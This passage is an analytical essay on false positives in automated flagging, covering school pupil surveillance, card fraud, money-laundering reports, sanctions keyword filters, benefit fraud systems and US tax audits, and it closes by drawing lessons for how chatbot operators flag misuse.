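According to Meta's report on Facebook, the company terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, nearly all for "account integrity", a category that presumably consists mostly of fake accounts. It terminated about 2.1 million accounts for reasons other than account integrity and fraud. Their owners made about 844,000 complaints, and Meta restored about 262,000 accounts, or one in eight of those terminated. The report doesn't include the number of restored accounts that Meta had accused of child exploitation, but it does include figures for posts. Users appealed 55,618 removals under the child exploitation policy, and Meta restored 25,689 of the posts. The policy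 also covers innocent nudity, so many of those posts may have been family pictures that led to no accusation of abuse.

In March 2026, Meta announced that the Oversight Board would review its approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

### Monitoring what pupils write

Thousands of American school districts use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that a child may harm themselves or others. A flag can reach a counsellor, a head teacher or the police.

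An early case shows how little context these systems had. Herold (2019) reports that a Texas school district hired Social Sentinel to monitor public social media posts. The company's algorithms flagged a 31-year-old comic book artist who had tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats. The alert went to the superintendent and the district's chief of police, among others.

The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district uses monitoring software called Gaggle. The district says Gaggle combines AI with trained safety staff to look for signs of depression, self-harm, drug use, bullying and violence. The Lawrence Journal-World reported nearly 190 alerts in the first few weeks, many outside school hours, and the superintendent admitted that the rollout had not gone smoothly.

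The Associated Press later obtained the district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged that almost two-thirds were not concerning, including more than 200 false alarms about homework.

A precision of a little over one-third is much higher than in the worked case. Depression and bullying are far more common among teenagers than planned attacks, and Gaggle's staff help review the material. But the false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has published how many essays and messages the software scanned. The figures also don't show what the software missed, since officials reviewed only the alerts.

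Some of the people affected had interests or assignments that looked alarming. Gaggle flagged a photography class for suspected nudity, and the pupils had to go to the principal's office. The software had automatically deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so they could prove the mistake only because some of them had copies elsewhere. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts. Gaggle also flagged Natasha Torkzaban, a pupil who was editing a friend's college essay, because it contained the words "mental health". She and other student journalists and artists have since sued the district.

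A school district in Washington State provides one of the few comparisons of pupils with different interests. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. The share was about 1 in 4 at the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, where one pupil had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene.

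Young writers and artists got 2.5 times their share of alerts, and the reason seems to be their topics or style. But the figures include both correct and mistaken alerts. Arts pupils may also write more on their school accounts, or more of them may be struggling. To separate these explanations, the district would need to know what share of each school's alerts were mistaken and how much writing the software scanned there.

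Supporters argue that a false alarm does little damage if an adult handles it kindly. A counsellor in the same district said an alert let her meet a pupil she might not have met otherwise. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". In West Palm Beach, Florida, a similar product called Lightspeed Alert picked up something threatening that two pupils had typed about a teacher and then deleted. A pupil there said staff took the two away about five minutes later.

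That defence is convincing if an alert leads to a conversation, but one in Tennessee in August 2023 led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl. Friends had teased her about her complexion by calling her "Mexican", and she replied in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

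Gaggle arguably worked as designed, since the sentence is a threat if read literally. The consequences were severe because of how adults responded, under a Tennessee law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". A vendor can choose its threshold on the assumption that a counsellor will read the alert, but under a law like Tennessee's the same alert can have far harsher consequences.

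Polk County in Florida shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alert was right. Its schools received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases led to involuntary hospitalisation for a mental health assessment. Those hospitalisations may have saved some children's lives, but an attorney quoted by Lurye says that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. We can't tell from the number of hospitalisations which effect was larger, because it reflects what adults decided, not whether the children were in danger.

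*Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* found no independent research showing that these systems make pupils safer. The dozens of threats in Lawrence are the district's own count, and nobody knows how many of those pupils teachers would have noticed anyway.

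## Field evidence: fraud, money-laundering and benefit checks

A bank can ask a customer about a flagged card payment, and a tax office can ask for receipts to check a flagged return. Financial investigators therefore find out whether a flag was right more often than a chatbot's reviewers do. Some tax offices also audit people chosen at random, which reveals what their classifiers miss. The exception is money laundering, because nobody follows up most money-laundering flags.

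### Card payments that a text message can clear

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, studied about 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. The records contained 122,913 reports of fraudulent use of a card number, or 1 for every 7,400 transactions, close to the base rate in the worked case.

The bank's existing system judged each payment by its own details. Wedge and colleagues built a model that also used the card's history, such as the customer's usual spending and the number of countries they had shopped in. They compared the two on 1.85 million transactions, with thresholds that caught roughly 89% of the fraud. They also tried a version that gave more weight to large payments.

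| System | False positives | Precision | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 289,124 | 12% | €445,000 |
| New model | 53,592 | 41% | €678,000 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 22% | €255,000 |

All of these transactions came from cards with fraud at some point in their history, so 2.3% of them were fraudulent. If fraud were as rare as in the full records, the new model's false-positive rate of 3% would give a precision of about 0.4%, not 41%. The 0.4% is probably too low, since cards with no history of fraud may set off fewer false alarms, but the 41% is a poor guide to precision on the bank's ordinary traffic. The paper quotes an industry estimate that 1 in 5 flagged payments is fraud, which is a better guide to what banks experienced at the time.

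The version with the fewest false positives would have cost the bank more than its old system because it missed more of the expensive frauds. The cheapest version had two and a half times as many false positives. These results follow from Wedge and colleagues' assumptions that half of wrongly declined payments would succeed on a second try and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on the rest. Under these assumptions, a false positive from the existing system cost the bank about €1.10 on average. The calculation leaves out the customer's embarrassment at the till and the shop's lost sale, although the paper cites a survey in which 32% of shoppers stopped using a merchant after a declined payment.

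Most people tolerate such low precision because a false flag is easy to clear. The bank texts the customer to ask whether they made the payment, they reply yes, and the payment goes through on the next attempt. If 1 in 5 flags is right, four customers confirm a legitimate payment for every fraud the bank stops.

Messaging the cardholder to confirm a payment works because the cardholder is the potential victim, not the suspect. The real customer knows whether the payment is theirs and has no reason to lie, while a thief with a stolen card number usually doesn't have the customer's phone. A chatbot operator could send a similar message to the collector who asked about the strychnine bottle, but a poisoner would give the same reassuring answer as a genuine collector.

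Cardholders also report frauds that the bank missed, because they see the charges on their statements. A bank can therefore estimate its recall, and it largely avoids the selective labels problem.

### Money-laundering reports that nobody follows up

Banks must also report customers whose transactions suggest money laundering. They usually begin with automated monitoring, and the reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which decides what to pass to the police. Official figures give some idea of what happens next:

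| Place and period | Flags | Next step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2014 | almost 1 million transactions | authorities investigated | 10% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | over 3 million transactions | 92,043 declared suspicious | 3% |
| Germany, 2025 | 374,693 reports | 67,024 analyses passed on | 18% |
| United Kingdom, 2024–25 | about 58,000 requests for consent to a payment | 2,048 account freezes and similar measures | 3.5% |

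The European figure comes from the police agency Europol, via Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*. The Dutch figures are from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), the German ones from PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the British ones from The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries.

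These shares don't measure precision either, because nobody learns whether a report was right if the police never look at it. German prosecutors did send back 41,743 results in 2025, and about 96% concerned cases they had dropped. The German unit objects that a dropped case isn't a failure, because its reports also help investigate the crimes that produced the money. That is reasonable, but PayTechLaw points out that the unit gives no solid data on how often this happens.

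In the Dutch figures, just over half of the transactions that the unit declared suspicious (47,047) involved people whom investigators already suspected. Such a match shows that the police were interested in the customer, but not that the bank had a good reason to flag the payment.

Dutch firms report transactions that exceed a fixed limit, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, or that somebody finds suspicious. The fixed limits produced 60% of the reports but only about 13% of the transactions that FIU-the Netherlands declared suspicious. These shares imply that a report based on suspicion was roughly ten times as likely to be declared suspicious as one based on a limit (about 7% against 0.7%). A crude rule can therefore produce most of the reports, even though few of them are useful. FIU-the Netherlands also describes a money transfer firm that added two countries to its high-risk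 list and then had to report every transaction connected with them, including past ones, so people sending money to relatives there were flagged for the destination alone.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of the criminal investigations opened by the tax service, 88.6% concerned someone with at least one bank filing. Because this is a share of investigations, it is closer to recall than to precision, and many of the filings were routine notices of large cash payments. Only 11.7% of the investigations had started from a filing. Subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share that helps somebody is higher, but FinCEN doesn't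 publish it.

A bank that reports a suspicion often doesn't learn what came of it. Britain's National Crime Agency doesn't routinely tell firms, because investigations are sensitive. Compliance staff therefore work without feedback, as did the students who began to call purple dots blue.

Penalties encourage banks to over-report. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025 for breaches of the reporting law, but banks face no comparable fine for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts used a model to show that excessive fines lead banks to report so much that the reports become less informative.

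A bank can also close the account, which harms the customer far more than a report that nobody reads. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over financial-crime concerns in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the country's financial regulator. Many of the closures may have been justified, but the figures don't show how many were not. British and American law forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so an innocent customer may never learn what needs explaining and can't clear up the mistake by text message.

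Language models don't yet offer an easy solution to false positives. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, gave seven openly available models a set of synthetic transactions, a third of which were illicit. The models flagged nearly every transaction, so their precision was only 32% to 34%. In the full set of about a million transactions, only 0.12% were illicit, so precision would be about 0.12%, the same as from flagging every transaction. The poor results were partly due to the prompts, which didn't clearly identify the transaction to judge and sometimes left it out.

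### Damascus steel and tardigrades

American payment companies are not allowed to handle money for people, firms or governments under US sanctions. Venmo (2020), a payment app owned by PayPal, says it therefore checks payment notes for the names of sanctioned countries, people and organisations. If a note raises concern, Venmo pauses the payment and may ask the sender to explain. It aims to respond within 72 hours.

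Knife collectors have run into this problem with Damascus steel, a patterned steel they prize for its looks. It shares its name with the capital of Syria, long one of the main targets of US sanctions. In *UGLY*, a thread on a knife forum, a member describes buying a custom Damascus knife and finding the payment "pending" for government reasons. It cleared overnight. Another member's payment cleared after a day, but by then the seller had changed his mind. In a second thread, *PayPal doesn't want you to buy knives*, a member needed a few days and a phone call to get a payment cleared.

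These stories are anonymous, and PayPal doesn't seem to have confirmed that "Damascus" is on any list. A knife could also attract attention as a weapon, and one forum member thought PayPal simply reviewed sales at random. But pipe smokers report similar holds on payments that didn't involve weapons. In coyja's *PayPal Comments and the Term Syria(n) May be Hazardous to Your Account!*, a buyer wrote "thanks for the Syrian", meaning a type of tobacco, and had to explain the word to PayPal. The hold lasted about a week. Shoenberger, a journalist, tested the checks deliberately in *PayPal and Venmo's anti-terrorism regulations are causing headaches for average businesses* by sending a relative a small payment labelled "Cuba bill". PayPal held it at once, asked both of them what "Cuba" meant, and released the money after eight days. The knife collectors' explanation is therefore very likely right,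 but their experiences probably reflect older rules, because the US broadly relaxed its Syria sanctions in May 2025.

The best-documented case involves tardigrades, microscopic animals with a devoted following. According to VICE's *PayPal Is Stalling Cute Tardigrade Merch*, PayPal stalled sales of tardigrade ornaments and badges in 2020. The reporter searched the sanctions list and found Tardigrade Limited, a company owned by a Balkan arms dealer. PayPal said sellers who went through its review would have no further trouble with the word. One small business had already renamed its badge "water bear", and a larger shop worried that enthusiasts searching for tardigrades would no longer find its products.

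Such filters can miss notes that sound far worse. Shoenberger's *Venmo is all about fast cash—unless you mention Syria* describes a 2020 test by Slate in which the filter caught "Persian" but let "bomb" and "hitman" through. This result makes sense if the filter isn't meant to catch murderers. These holds were correct by the policy standard, which was to review any payment that matched the list, but they were false positives when judged by harm and intent.

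The rule can also make sense for the company. In 2015 PayPal agreed to pay $7.7 million over 486 sanctions violations, or nearly $16,000 each. If holding a harmless payment costs the company $5, it breaks even when 1 held payment in about 3,000 would otherwise have led to a penalty of that size, though this calculation leaves out the lost knife sale.

Collectors soon learned to avoid the filter. Forum members tell each other to leave the note blank, and one writes codes such as "BFDAM" instead of the words. A sanctions evader would do the same, so the filter increasingly catches only people who don't know the word is a problem. Bottle collectors could also learn to leave out or disguise words when they use a chatbot, and an operator would then lose the context that shows a question is about glass.

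### Benefit systems that accused claimants

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. It compared the income claimants reported each week with the wages employers reported each quarter, which it spread evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income after that would seem to have hidden $462 a week.

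MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from about two years:

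| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Card fraud systems achieve a precision of about 15%. MiDAS ruined people because the agency treated a weak signal as proof of fraud, whereas a bank would text the customer. Findings that involved a person were wrong less often, which may be because human involvement helped or because people handled different cases, but nearly half were still wrong. That fits the experiments in which reviewers gave too much weight to weak evidence.

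The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had more human involvement and did more damage. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed their childcare allowances. If parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the fees themselves, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the Dutch state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

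Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes one part of this, a risk model that scored applications from 2013 onward and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the riskiest applications but got no explanation of the score, so it was hard to do more than look for something wrong. In some group investigations, officials reportedly assumed that 80% of the parents were cheating, an invented base rate that was far too high.

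Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained the model and reconstructed how it scored people. The model used 315 pieces of information and had learned from 12,707 earlier investigations. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that limited Dutch and seeming shy to a social worker both counted against people. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes describe a bias that disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. They write that the model ended in 2023, after the investigation was published, but the city had already suspended it in 2021.

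Limited Dutch is a style signal, like the learners' English that triggered AI-text detectors. It may really have predicted the label, because the city's records counted mistakes on forms along with deliberate fraud, and people who struggle with the language presumably make more mistakes. In that case, the model flagged people for investigation when they needed help with the paperwork.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a system that selected new welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the system used 15 data points and was trained on past cases, and an employee did the checking. The city excluded sensitive characteristics and tested for bias before the launch. It found some bias, adjusted the training data to reduce it, and ran a live pilot in 2023.

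The pilot was still biased, including against women, and Amsterdam scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The bias had apparently changed direction. Mark, a technology speaker, writes in the newsletter *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the first version wrongly targeted migrants and men, while the later one wrongly targeted Dutch nationals and women.

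One explanation is that the correction fitted the old cases but did not carry over to new applicants. Another is chance, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If a group contains 200 honest applicants and the system flags 20% of them, the margin of error is more than five percentage points either way. The city could measure the problem because it knew each applicant's sex and nationality, but it would have had no way to notice unfairness to people with an unusual source of income, such as selling old bottles at weekend fairs.

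Amsterdam's failure is the most informative of the four, even though it did the least harm. Careful, well-meaning designers still couldn't predict from historical data whom the errors would affect. They found out after a few months rather than a decade because they ran a pilot and published the outcome.

### Tax audits and what random checks reveal

The US tax service, the IRS, doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated race from names and places of residence, and found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

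Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers that the IRS checks heavily. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examined a spike in audit rates among taxpayers with almost no income in 2014. The peak fell from about 1.2% to about 0.7% when projects that check eligibility for the credit were excluded, so those projects explain at least about half of the spike.

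A higher audit rate for black taxpayers would be fair in some sense if they underpaid more often, just as some of the classifiers that flagged African-American English might have been responding to real abuse. Ordinary audit records can't show whether black taxpayers underpay more often, because the IRS chose whom to audit. But the IRS also thoroughly audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, which shows what inspectors would have found among people the usual system doesn't select.

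Elzayn and colleagues used about 72,000 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, to simulate other ways of selecting returns. If the IRS had selected the returns with the most unpaid tax, it would not have audited black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. The disparity grew when a simulated system tried to minimise audits that end with no change to the tax bill, or when it looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of unpaid tax in general.

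An audit that ends with no change is a false positive by the policy standard, so minimising such audits means maximising precision. This spares honest taxpayers, but it also steers audits towards tax credit claims, where errors are common, small and easy to confirm, and away from business owners' hidden income, which is large and hard to prove.

The measure of success can also count wrongly denied credits as successes. The IRS conducts most audits of these credits by post and usually disallows the credit when a taxpayer doesn't reply. The records then show an audit that changed the tax bill, even if the person was entitled to the money and never opened the letter. MiDAS similarly treated people who didn't reply as guilty of fraud.

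### Which failures come from rarity

When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even if nobody has made a mistake. Most false alarms in card fraud detection arise this way, and probably many in money-laundering detection do too.

A low base rate doesn't explain the false accusations from MiDAS. Its averaging rule gave the wrong result for nearly everyone who had worked for part of a quarter, and such people are typical claimants for unemployment benefit. If half of all claimants had been cheating, a larger share of its findings would have been right, but Michigan would still have accused the same honest people. The state could have avoided most of the harm by using weekly wage records, or by asking an employer before accusing anyone.

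| Case | What mainly went wrong | Does it follow from rarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | few payments are fraudulent | yes |
| Money-laundering reports | rarity, fixed reporting limits, one-sided penalties | partly |
| Sanctions words | rarity, and matching words without context | partly |
| MiDAS | a wrong calculation, and penalties without a hearing | hardly at all |
| Dutch childcare benefits | harsh repayment rules, and nationality as a risk sign | hardly at all |
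| Rotterdam | labels that mixed mistakes with fraud | no |
| Amsterdam | a correction for bias that failed on new cases | no |
| US tax audits | a measure of success that favours easy cases | no |

The sorting is rough because the causes can make each other worse. When misuse is rare, the people checked include many who are innocent. Bad data can then determine which of them are wrongly flagged, and a harsh procedure can determine what happens to them. But the sorting still shows why "misuse is rare, so errors are inevitable" is a poor defence for a benefits office whose data or procedures caused most of the harm.

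### What carries over to AI misuse

A chatbot operator is more like a bank reporting money laundering than a bank checking card payments for fraud. It seldom learns what a flagged user went on to do, it has no equivalent of the cardholder who reports a missed fraud, and regulators and the press react much more strongly to a miss than to a false flag. If money-laundering reporting is any guide, these conditions lead to more and more flags that are less and less useful. Anthropic faced the same pressure when Fable 5 went offline for 19 days because of one missed technique.

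In the BBVA test, a fraud that the existing system missed cost the bank about €26 on average, so the bank could tolerate missing one in nine. Nobody would accept that rate for help with a biological weapon, so an operator needs a lower threshold, which will flag more innocent people. The bank's example shows that this is bearable when an innocent person can clear a flag within minutes. The danger of a pathogen does not justify making a mistaken ban difficult to reverse.

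Random audits would work less well for detecting misuse than for checking taxes. Errors on tax returns are common, so a random sample contains many of them. If an operator reviewed 72,000 random conversations and misuse occurred in 1 of 10,000, it would expect to find about seven cases, far too few to estimate recall or learn which topics are associated with misuse. The sample would still measure the overall false-positive rate well.

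Operators should also be careful how they measure success. An operator that judged its classifier by the share of flags it confirmed might come to favour misuse that is easy to confirm, as the tax service did. The easiest flags to confirm would often involve people who write openly about alarming subjects, while flagging a careful attacker who leaves little evidence would lower that share. If the operator also treated every unappealed ban as correct, it would repeat the mistake of MiDAS and the postal audits, because it would count a collector who gave up and left as a poisoner.
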